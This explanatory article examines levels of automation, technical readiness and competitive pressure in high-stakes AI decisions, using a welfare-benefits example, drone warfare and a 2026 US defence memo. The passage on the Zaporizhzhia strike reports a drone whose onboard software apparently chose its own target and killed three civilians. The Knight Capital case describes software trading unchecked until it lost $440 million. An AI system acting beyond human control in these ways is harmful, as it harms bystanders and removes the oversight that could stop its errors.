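# Automation levels in high-stakes AI decisions: technical readiness, outside pressure and the human role

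## What are levels of automation, and what roles can people have in a decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make, or help make, decisions that people once made alone. Hospitals, welfare agencies, banks, employers and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) this way in decisions about treatment, benefits, credit, jobs and the use of force. The arrangements range from software that produces a recommendation for a person, who then decides, to software that makes the decision itself, with a person finding out later or not at all. Researchers describe these arrangements by their *level of automation*, meaning how much of a step in a decision the machine does without a person.

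Much of the debate about AI in high-stakes decisions is about whether a system runs at a high level of automation because tests have shown that it works, or because the organisation is under pressure from rivals, costs and caseloads. The rest is about when people should advise, approve or decide. The terms used for both come mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines such as aircraft, submersibles and power plants.

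### The four stages of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work that a person and a machine can share into four stages, which together form the decision chain: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Suppose a welfare office pays housing benefit to a woman whose bank records show £400 a month that she left off her form. A person or a machine has to fetch the records (acquisition), compare them with the form and estimate how likely fraud is (analysis), decide whether to keep paying, ask for documents or suspend the benefit (decision), and then change the payment order and post the letter (action).

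The office can automate each stage to a different degree. A program might fetch every claimant's records and post every letter without supervision, while an official still assesses each claim by hand. Calling the whole office "automated" or "manual" would not show which stages people handle.

The level of automation can also vary within a single stage. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) give examples in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction. In acquisition, a system that turns a radar sensor to lock on to a target has a low level of automation, and one that sorts incoming information by priority has a medium level. In analysis, a system that extends a trend from past sensor data has a low level, and one that produces a summary adapted to the context has a high level.

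The same chapter distinguishes analysis from decision. A machine that analyses makes an inference, whereas a machine that decides has to build in assumptions, stated or unstated, about costs and values. In the benefit claim, let *p* be the estimated probability that the claim is fraudulent, *L* the loss from paying a fraudulent claim, and *H* the harm from stopping an honest one. To minimise expected cost, the office should stop the payment when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *L*). If the office counts both errors as equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If it counts the harm to an honest claimant as four times the loss, the threshold is 0.8. The same analysis, with a score of 0.7, would stop the woman's rent money under the first policy and let it through under the second, so whoever set the threshold made part of the decision on her claim, probably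 long before she applied.

### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of automation came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how operators remotely control submersibles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but according to the book, the 1978 report was never intended to provide any.

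Later writers usually reprint the scale in a shortened form that covers choosing a decision and an action. The table follows the wording in *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018).

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 | Offers a set of options | Chooses and acts, and may ignore the options |
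| 3 | Offers a restricted set of options | Chooses among them |
| 4 | Offers a restricted set and suggests one | Still makes the final decision and carries it out |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Decides, but allows a veto before acting | Vetoes or lets it pass |
| 7 | Decides, acts and must report afterwards | Hears what happened |
| 8 | Decides and acts, and reports only on request | Has to ask |
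| 9 | Decides and acts, and reports only when its own criteria call for it | May never hear |
| 10 | As at 9, and also determines whether to act at all | Nothing |

At levels 1 to 4, the person decides, and the machine gradually takes over proposing options. At level 5, the machine proposes an option and carries it out only if the person consents. At level 6, the machine decides, but the person can veto its choice. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the machine acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

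The numbers only rank the levels, so some steps matter more than others. Going from 5 to 6 changes who has to act to prevent a mistake, which matters far more to a claimant than going from 8 to 9. The wording also varies between versions of the scale. In the one that Hornbæk and colleagues print, level 6 gives the person a set time to veto, which is important in any busy office but missing from the version above. They also show that systems with the same purpose can be at different levels. A system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, which the pilot may ignore, is at about level 4. One that takes control when the pilot fails to act could be anywhere from 5 to 8, depending on how long it gives the pilot and what it tells them.

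### One benefit claim at four levels

At level 4, the official's screen shows the undeclared £400, the available actions, and a suggestion to suspend the benefit. She phones the claimant, learns that the money came from a sister repaying a loan, asks for a letter from the sister, and keeps the benefit running. She enters that choice herself. The machine has an *advisory role*, since it gives a judgement that someone else may reject. The official has the *final decision role* because she settles the outcome of the case, subject only to later appeal or audit.

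At level 5 the screen looks much the same, except for a button marked "approve". If she presses it, the system suspends the benefit and sends the letter. If she doesn't press it, even because she forgot, the claimant keeps getting the benefit.

At level 6, the screen shows a suspension scheduled to start in five working days, with a button to cancel it. If the official forgets to cancel it, the benefit stops. Suppose two offices, one at level 5 and one at level 6, have the same software, scores and staff. In each, the system flags 300 claims a week and the official has time to read 100. In the level 5 office, the other 200 claimants go on receiving benefit, some of them fraudulently, while in the level 6 office they lose it although nobody has opened their files.

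At level 8, the system suspends the benefit without showing the official the case. When the claimant calls to ask why, the official looks up the record and finds the suspension and its stated reason. She can explain the decision and perhaps help with an appeal, but she had no part in making it.

In principle, then, an official can prevent the suspension at levels 4, 5 and 6. Experiments are needed to find out how often she would, because automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking) can lead her to treat a suggestion almost as an order.

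### The roles a person can hold

The official was a decider at level 4 and an approver with a veto at levels 5 and 6, though at level 6 the official could only veto. People can also have roles further removed from individual cases. A monitor watches the system as it runs and can step in, but doesn't examine each claim. An auditor reviews a sample of finished cases, which is too late to help a claimant pay this month's rent, but the auditor may notice that the system keeps mistaking family loans for wages, a pattern that someone reading one file at a time could easily miss. An author of the rules sets the threshold and decides which benefits the system covers and which claims must go to a person.

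Offices with large caseloads tend to need that last role. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) mention hybrid arrangements in which a person sets rules for different kinds of case or decides a batch at once. They add that all such arrangements leave some cases without human intervention.

Monitoring can be harder than it sounds. Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and those can be an arbitrary collection with little support. A 1983 volume from the National Academies Press describes jobs of this kind in process-control industries. The operator plays an important part only rarely and at unpredictable moments, but may then have seconds or minutes to absorb a great deal of information, and a wrong decision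 can be very expensive.

The remaining role is adviser, in which a person advises the machine and the machine makes the final decision. In the welfare office, the official would type a note about the sister's loan, and the system would treat it as one more input in deciding whether to suspend the benefit. The ten-level scale doesn't include this role. Its machines advise people at the lower levels and inform them at the higher ones, but none of them takes a person's advice before deciding. A recent scale does include the role.

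### Autonomy scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. AI agents are systems built on AI models that take actions through tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. At level 1, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over the agent's part. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences, and the user can comment or request changes but may be unable to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked or needs consent for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer, who has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

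Their running example is an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. To choose a format, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks one and asks the user to approve or reject it. These levels describe a whole run of work, in which the agent may take hundreds of small steps and consult the user about three of them, so the 1978 scale fits a single decision better.

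Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise, and level 4 to work with many lower-stakes decisions. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4. Engineers use a separate scale, technology readiness levels, to measure how well a system has been shown to work, and the levels of driving automation are another scale.

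Their proposed test for autonomy somewhat blurs the separation between autonomy and capability. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then add human help step by step until it reaches a set score, and assign the autonomy level based on how much help it needed. An agent built to act alone but bad at its task would need a lot of help, so it would get a low autonomy level even though, in use, it would act without asking anybody.

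The same role name can also mean different things in different scales. In one of the scales compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a human invokes it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the human and the agent is in charge. Sheridan and Verplank's older ten-level scale remains a common reference point. For example, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets out five new levels and matches each to a range on that scale.

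### In, on and out of the loop

A coarser scale has only three levels. A human *in the loop* approves each action, a human *on the loop* watches and can step in, and a human *out of the loop* does neither. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, and it uses almost the same divisions. It distinguishes between agents with a human involved in every action, agents that act while a human can intervene, and agents that operate without real-time oversight.

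The labels fit the clear cases but are harder to apply to intermediate ones. At level 6, the official can stop each suspension before it takes effect, but suspensions don't need her approval. By the definition, she is therefore on the loop at most, though her agency might well announce that it keeps a human in the loop. An approver in Feng and colleagues' sense is in the loop only for the few actions that need consent. Their observer, who has a log and an off-switch, can watch and step in to a limited extent, but Liu and colleagues put that arrangement in their highest risk tier.

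The labels also leave out the stage of the decision chain, the time available and the information on the screen. An official is "in the loop" whether she has ten seconds or an hour for each claim. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind, so someone can sign off every case and still be out of the loop in that sense. Irons and colleagues explain that an "out-of-the-loop error" happens when a person has to correct an automated system after it has excluded her from the earlier work, but lacks the awareness to do so.

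### How far to automate when the stakes are high

That state of mind explains the advice in the 2000 paper. Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their framework judges automation first by its effect on human performance, and second by how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences are. Irons and colleagues report that the paper recommended low to moderate automation of the decision and action stages in high-stakes settings. If the machine fails or makes a mistake, a person has to take over, and someone who has only been watching may not know enough about the situation to do so. On the ten-level scale, the advice most likely means stopping near the middle, where a person still chooses or approves.

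Aviation bodies have drawn similar conclusions. In a 2003 design standard, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that users cannot maintain awareness of a system passively, and that less involvement may slow their responses in an emergency and, over time, erode their skills. According to training slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works correctly and greater problems when it fails, although a more transparent system can reduce those problems.

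The evidence for the 2000 advice is mixed. Irons and colleagues cite several studies in which automating the decision reduced people's awareness, and one with a contrary result. Their review also reports that automating acquisition, analysis or action brings more benefit and less trouble than automating the decision, whereas the 2000 advice is to limit automation of action too. The review and the advice are compatible if a person makes the choice before the automatic action, as when a machine only posts a letter that an official decided to send.

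Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic doubt. Replying to the human factors researcher Kaber, they agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fail to match what happens in real life. They want researchers to study the problems of real workplaces instead of constrained, artificial situations. Work in a welfare office also differs from work in a cockpit. The official seldom has to take control within seconds, and she is more likely to fail by never noticing the mistaken suspension. The 2000 paper's reasoning plausibly extends to her, since someone who has not worked through a claim in a year is badly placed to spot a wrong one, but that is an inference from other kinds of work.

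## Is a more automated system a more mature one?

A system's automation level describes how the machine and the staff divide the work. *Technical maturity* is a separate measure of how well the system has been shown to work in the conditions in which it will be used. If a welfare office's software suspends benefits without asking anyone, it is at level 8 of the ten-level scale, whether the office tested it for five years or installed it last week. A system that only gives advice can therefore be more mature than one that acts on its own.

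### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often express maturity as a technology readiness level (TRL) on a nine-step scale. NASA introduced the scale for its own projects, and funding bodies and defence agencies later adopted it. The steps differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, follow a European version in which the evidence comes from laboratory work at TRLs 1 to 4, relevant or simulated conditions at 5 and 6, and real operation at 7 to 9.

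For example, at TRL 1 the developers of a program to find undeclared income in benefit claims have only a basic principle, that such income leaves traces in bank records. At TRL 2 they have a concept for the program, and at TRL 3 an experiment on old claims shows that the idea can work. At TRL 4 the parts run together in the laboratory. The developers then test the program on realistic claims (TRL 5) and demonstrate it in conditions close to the benefits office's routine (TRL 6). At TRL 7 a prototype runs on live claims in the office. By TRL 8 the system is complete and has passed its checks, and at TRL 9 it has been shown to work in sustained use.

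None of these steps depends on whether the program suspends a benefit or only suggests it, so a program that only makes suggestions could reach TRL 9. But the evidence covers only the use that the office tested. Suppose officials have worked with the program's suggestions for three years and made few mistakes, partly because they noticed and corrected the program's errors. If the office now lets the same program act alone, it has much less evidence about the new arrangement than about the old one.

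### Readiness of machine-learning systems

TRLs suit AI less well than they suit spacecraft parts. As Vasquez and colleagues explain, AI systems depend on their data, behave partly at random and can get worse when conditions shift, so one that passed its laboratory tests may fail unpredictably in use. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to deal with this in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. Their ten levels run from 0 (first principles) to 9 (deployment), with a review before a project moves up.

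On this scale, a system's level is that of its least mature part, so a well-tested fraud model with a new, untested link to the payment system counts as new. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. At level 7, engineers integrate the parts and test them together. Deployment also requires monitoring, because performance can decline without anyone noticing. If employers start reporting wages in a different format, a program that worked last year may start to flag honest claimants.

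A sample record card from the same paper shows that a program can score well on a test and still be far from ready. The card puts a program that analyses images of brain tissue at level 4, although its accuracy is above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. That result assumes that new images come from exactly the same sensor as the training images. The developers had not validated the program for other diseases, and the card requires a human expert in the loop.

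A readiness level also needs a stated task. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, plotted the readiness of various AI technologies against their generality, the range of tasks and settings that a technology has to handle, and found that only narrow technologies reached the high levels. A program that reads typed figures on one standard form might be at TRL 9 while one meant to understand any letter a claimant sends is still at TRL 4, so "document-reading AI" has no single level. General-purpose models have improved greatly since that study, but the advice to fix the task before stating a level still holds. An agency that buys a general model because it does well on many tasks still has to show that the model works on housing benefit.

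### What the driving levels mean

The car industry's automation scale is the one people most often mistake for a measure of quality. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system also brings the car to safety if something goes wrong, but only under set conditions. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to those conditions.

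The standard describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" and states that they imply no order of merit or technical sophistication. Manufacturers assign a level according to what they designed the system to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify the level. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore a Level 4 system from its first day on the road, even if a test driver is ready to take over.

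J3016 also defines human roles by what the designers expect of people. Under the standard, a person who falls asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still the user who is ready to take over. Finding out whether real drivers meet that expectation requires observing them.

A system at a higher level can even be easier to build than one at a lower level. J3016 gives the example of driverless airport shuttles, which have carried passengers at Level 4 for decades on fixed, enclosed tracks. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology. The standard therefore requires a description of any system from Level 1 to Level 4 to include both its level and its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is designed to work.

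*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people still treat the levels as a ranking. The habit is understandable because the levels run roughly in order of how much of the driving the machine does. The paper also cites a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Advertising may explain that belief as well as the numbering does.

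### Four systems, four combinations

Real systems fill all four combinations of maturity and automation.

| | Advisory | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Mature** | Ground-proximity warnings in airliners | Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks |
| **Immature** | A pilot tool that screens schoolchildren's growth from photographs | Knight Capital's trading software of August 2012 |

Airliners have carried ground-proximity warning systems since the 1970s. These warn the crew to pull up, but the pilot still flies the aircraft. The school tool described in *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) is also advisory but much newer. It estimates body measurements from ordinary photographs so that staff can refer a child for a proper examination. About a dozen schools had used it at the time of the paper.

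*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software in 2012 with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The software placed orders by itself and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. This was ordinary trading software, and automated trading was already well established, but the new release was immature. Lavin and colleagues' rule about changed components is meant to prevent this situation.

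### How errors become harm

Maturity and automation both affect how much harm a system does, in different ways. A simple formula separates them:

expected harm per case = error rate × chance that an error reaches action × cost of a wrong action

A system's maturity mostly determines how often it makes errors, or at least how well people know its error rate. The chance that an error leads to action depends mostly on the level of automation, which affects whether a person can stop the error and does.

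Suppose one benefit system acts without human review and is wrong in one of every 1,000 cases. Every error reaches a claimant. Another system is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, but officials review its output and catch 80% of the errors, so ten reach claimants. To match the first system, the officials would have to catch 49 of the 50 errors, or 98%.

The cost of errors can reverse this ranking. Suppose nobody notices the automatic system's one error until the claimant has lost her flat, which costs £12,000. In the reviewed system, an official knows each file and can correct a mistake within days for £300. Ten such mistakes cost £3,000, a quarter as much as the single error.

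Srivastava and Sah give a more formal version:

E[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*]

Here *F* is a failure of the system, *H* is harm, *A* is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and *S* is the severity of the harm. The middle term is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation. If carrying out a failed output always causes harm, this probability equals the chance that a failed output is carried out, and the two formulas agree.

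*A* is the highest of three scores, for who has authority to decide, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect failures. This makes it hard to lower *A* by adding a token reviewer. For example, a system that needs a person's approval scores only 0.5 for authority, but its *A* may still be 0.9 if its errors usually go undetected for months.

The formula makes some strong assumptions. One is that harm comes only from the system's failures, which leaves out the harm a reviewer does by overturning a correct output. Another is that the level of automation does not change the failure rate. Srivastava and Sah admit that this may be false, because organisations may test a system more thoroughly before letting it act alone, or because an automatic system may handle more cases and so encounter more unusual ones. If organisations mainly automate what they have tested well,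 highly automated systems will tend to have lower error rates, but the formula cannot be used to determine whether organisations do this.

The severity of a failure may also depend on automation. Knight Capital's losses grew for as long as its software kept trading, so stopping it sooner would have reduced them.

Srivastava and Sah's use of the Knight Capital case shows how little one event can establish. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, then solve for the failure probability that gives a loss of $440 million, which is about 0.98. Taken literally, this means that about 98 in every 100 of the firm's software releases would fail, and no firm could stay in business at that rate. They have treated the loss from a single morning as an average over many releases. They use the same figures to estimate that stronger oversight would have cut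 the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing to $45 million, so these estimates are illustrations at best. They present the case as an illustration and leave testing the framework on real data to future work.

### Capability and reliability

The error rate in the formula has to come from the cases that the system will handle. Scores on general tests are a poor substitute, partly because they tend to measure whether a system can do a task at all, while a welfare office needs to know how often it fails.

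METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how the length of task a model can complete changes with the reliability required. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a 50% horizon of about one hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic.

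Horizons have grown a lot since then. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, with a 50% success horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably. But even an 80% success rate means 200 failures per 1,000 attempts, compared with one per 1,000 for the automatic benefit system above. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so a long horizon is not evidence of a low error rate on housing claims.

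### Institutional readiness

An organisation may not be ready to use a model that works well. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a human readiness check of whether operators know a system's limits and can understand what it shows them. It compares this to aviation, where pilots must be certified on a new system before they use it. Vasquez and colleagues report that when defence researchers added requirements such as governance and human readiness, some commercial products at TRL 9 scored as low as 1 on the new scale.

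Legara and colleagues extend the idea to the whole institution. They ask whether it has workable approvals and routines, suitable data, qualified people to oversee the system, funding beyond the pilot, and a legal basis that includes a way to contest results. Depending on the answers, a system may be ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or wider use, or not ready at all.

They developed this list from two projects in a large national school system. For the photograph tool, the team collected data and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more months because each site needed approvals and coordination. The schools also needed somewhere to refer the children the tool flagged. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. Before allowing wider use, internal reviewers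 asked for limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigmatising labels, consent procedures, and a formal route for referring children to help.

Legara and colleagues say that both projects stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons. This slightly oversimplifies the problem, since one obstacle for the photograph tool was whether its training data represented the children it would be used on, and unrepresentative data can make a model less accurate. Legara and colleagues also acknowledge that two cases do not validate the framework. Still, no accuracy test would have checked approvals, consent or referral routes.

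In a welfare office, some of these gaps would increase the harm that the formula estimates. More errors reach claimants when there are too few trained officials, and each error lasts longer and does more harm if there is no quick appeal route. The woman whose sister repaid a loan, for example, may go months without rent money before anyone looks at her letter. The formula doesn't account for a missing legal basis. If the office has no lawful power to use her bank records in this way, it should not run the program, however accurate it is.

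## How do speed and rivalry raise the level of automation?

A welfare office that requires an official for every claim loses time and money, but an army that requires a person for every strike may lose the battle, because its enemy can cut that person off from the weapon or act before she decides. Armed forces are therefore a good place to look for cases where pressure leads to automation before the technology is proven ready.

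### Jamming and the choice of targets

An ordinary attack drone sends camera pictures to its operator by radio, and the operator sends back steering commands. An enemy can jam this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming tends to work best near the target, where the defender's transmitters are close and the operator is far away. This is also where the operator has to choose what to hit.

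One answer is to automate only the end of a drone's flight. The operator still decides what to attack, marking the target while the link works, and software then steers the drone into it. Russia and Ukraine have both used AI in drones, often in this way, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita that draws on a New York Times investigation.

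That arrangement fails if the link breaks before the operator can see a target. Designers can instead connect the operator to the drone by fibre-optic cable, which keeps the person in control but limits the range. They can send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is little use against a moving target. Or they can let the drone look for a target by itself.

The best evidence that jamming drives such choices concerns navigation. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia probably chose this method because Ukrainian jamming had disrupted weapons that rely on satellite navigation. It is a fairly safe inference that jammed radio links also push designers towards automatic targeting, because a drone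 that needs no link can keep working when radio signals are jammed.

Jamming can push a commander to automate even when the machine is less accurate than a human operator. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone with an operator hits its target on 80% of flights when the link holds, and a self-targeting drone hits on 30%. Without jamming, any commander would choose the operator. If jamming breaks the link on 70% of flights, the operator's hit rate falls to 0.3 × 80%, or 24%, and the self-targeting drone becomes the better choice with its hit rate unchanged. In general, the commander gains by automating when *m* > *qh*, where *m* is the machine's hit rate, *h* is the operator's hit rate when the link holds, and *q* is the chance that it holds. The enemy can lower *q* at any time, which lowers the hit rate the machine needs to be the better choice.

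The inequality includes only hits on the intended target, so a commander who compares hit rates alone will miss a difference in how the drones fail. A piloted drone that loses its link will usually crash on the way, whereas a self-targeting drone that fails may attack the wrong thing.

Fast attacks also create pressure to automate. If 20 drones reach a base within two minutes and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, she can approve only eight. The base's defenders must let the other 12 drones through, find more officers, or let the guns fire without her approval.

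### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in their forties. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that onboard software then picked the exact target, probably the station's propane tanks.

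Recovered drones had no antennas for remote control, which suggested that nobody was steering them. Rzeczpospolita points out that this alone would prove little, since a drone without antennas could be flying a preprogrammed route. But the drones also carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that can run image-recognition software and cost a few hundred dollars. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the software was unencrypted, so investigators could read the object-recognition code. Experts who studied it said that the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

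Much remains uncertain. Nearly every account goes back to one New York Times investigation, which relied heavily on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The two intact drones its reporters saw came from earlier attacks, so they are better evidence about the type of weapon than about the drone used on 6 July. However, IBTimes Australia reports that investigators found the same computers in debris from that strike too. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, said that if the findings are confirmed, the 6 July strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

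It is also unclear whether automation caused the deaths. Local services told reporters that Russian drones in the area had been attacking petrol stations and propane tanks as well as military sites. If operators deliberately sent this drone to a petrol station, they had already put civilians in danger, even if its software then selected a poor target. A human pilot with a working link might have hit the tanks and killed more people.

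The drone's autonomy varied by stage of the decision chain. People chose the area. On arrival, the drone gathered and analysed images, picked an object and attacked it. It had no antenna, so it could not receive a veto or report what it had done. That puts the last part of the attack near the top of the ten-level scale. Bondar's description is more cautious than many of the headlines. She notes that such technology does not make every stage of an operation autonomous, according to Newsbeast's Greek report *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

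The targeting system looks immature. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls it experimental, and a Ukrainian drone expert told reporters that its developers had trained it in virtual reality. Russia may have been testing the system on a city when it carried out the strike.

### A game between two rivals

Jamming explains why one side might automate during a war. Rivalry can lead both sides to automate even when each would prefer that neither did. In a simple game that illustrates this, two states each decide whether a person must approve every strike. If both keep human approval, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one automates, it gains an advantage and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both automate, the advantage cancels out and each gets 2. Automated weapons also have accidents, which reduce the payoff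 of any state that automates by *a*.

| | State B keeps human approval | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps human approval** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 − *a* |
| **State A automates** | A gets 4 − *a*, B gets 1 | A gets 2 − *a*, B gets 2 − *a* |

If State B keeps human approval, State A does better by automating when 4 − *a* > 3, that is, when *a* < 1. If B automates, A does better by automating when 2 − *a* > 1, which is the same condition. So when *a* is below 1, A does better by automating regardless of what B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and get 2 − *a* each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

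A higher accident cost, *a*, can leave both states better off if it deters them from automating. At *a* = 0.4, both automate and each gets 1.6. At *a* = 0.9, they still automate, but each gets only 1.1. At *a* = 1.2, automation is no longer worthwhile, so both keep human approval and each gets 3. Making the weapons perfectly safe would raise the payoff from automating only to 2.

Real states meet more than once, which gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose they agree to keep human approval, and each will automate for good if it catches the other cheating. Let *δ* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to the next round compared with this one, and let *k* be the number of rounds before the other side notices. A cheat gets 4 − *a* for *k* rounds and 2 − *a* from then on, which averages out, with later rounds discounted, at

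(1 − *δ*ᵏ)(4 − *a*) + *δ*ᵏ(2 − *a*) = 4 − *a* − 2*δ*ᵏ

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 a round, so neither side gains by cheating as long as *δ*ᵏ ≥ (1 − *a*)/2. With *a* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.9, the condition holds for up to 11 rounds. If a round is a month, the agreement can survive if each side would notice cheating within 11 months, but not if noticing takes a year.

Verification is therefore crucial, but it is hard with autonomous weapons because a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software. In Ukraine, investigators needed wreckage and readable code to reach their conclusion about the Russian drones, and an encrypted module might have prevented them from reaching it. A state that is losing a war may also care little about future rounds, and then even quick detection won't deter it.

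In the basic game, accidents also harm only the state that automates. Suppose each automated force also causes harm *b* to the other side, for instance by firing on it by mistake during a truce. Neither state's choice affects the harm it suffers from the other's accidents, so each still does better by automating when *a* < 1, but each now ends up with 2 − *a* − *b*. The game leaves out harm to civilians unless a government counts it. If Russia did not care about the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia, for example, their deaths would add nothing to its *a*.

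Perhaps the biggest assumption is that automation brings an advantage. If self-targeting drones hit less often than piloted ones, the payoff for automating alone might be 2.5 before any accident, and a government would do better to wait. It can find this out by testing the weapon. But a government that merely believes it is in a race may act as though the table were correct, and its rival may then respond to those actions.

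### The US memo of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered his department, formerly the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026) memo calls military AI a race and sets deadlines.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Within 7 days of refusing a request for data from the department's central AI office | Justify the refusal |
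| Within 30 days of a new AI model's public release | Have it in use across the department |
| Within 30 days of the memo | Name at least three AI projects to speed up in each service, command and agency, and hand over catalogues of data |
| Within 90 days of the memo | Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| Within 180 days of the memo | Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services |
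| Within six months of the memo | Have users give a first demonstration of each of seven leading projects |

Hegseth also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes data-sharing rules, contracting and hiring, but also testing, evaluation and certification, which a department uses to learn how mature a system is. The memo is not evidence that the board has waived any particular test.

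Incentives also favor more automation. The central AI office has to rank projects by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A count of users would not distinguish an analyst who checks every suggestion from one who accepts them all.

One of the memo's seven projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Decision support is advisory, at least formally. The memo doesn't order any weapon to choose targets without a person, and it doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

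Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the game's terms, he thinks *a* is small compared with the loss from falling behind. He doesn't estimate either, but there is a strong case for his view.

One argument for using a system sooner is that waiting can also kill people. Suppose an army has a system that shoots down attacking drones but sometimes fires on friendly aircraft. Another year of testing would cut the expected deaths from such mistakes from four to one. During that year, a base without the system expects to lose ten people to drone attacks, so the delay would prevent three deaths but allow ten. On this argument, an army should stop testing and start using a system once another month of waiting would do more harm than it prevents in accidents.

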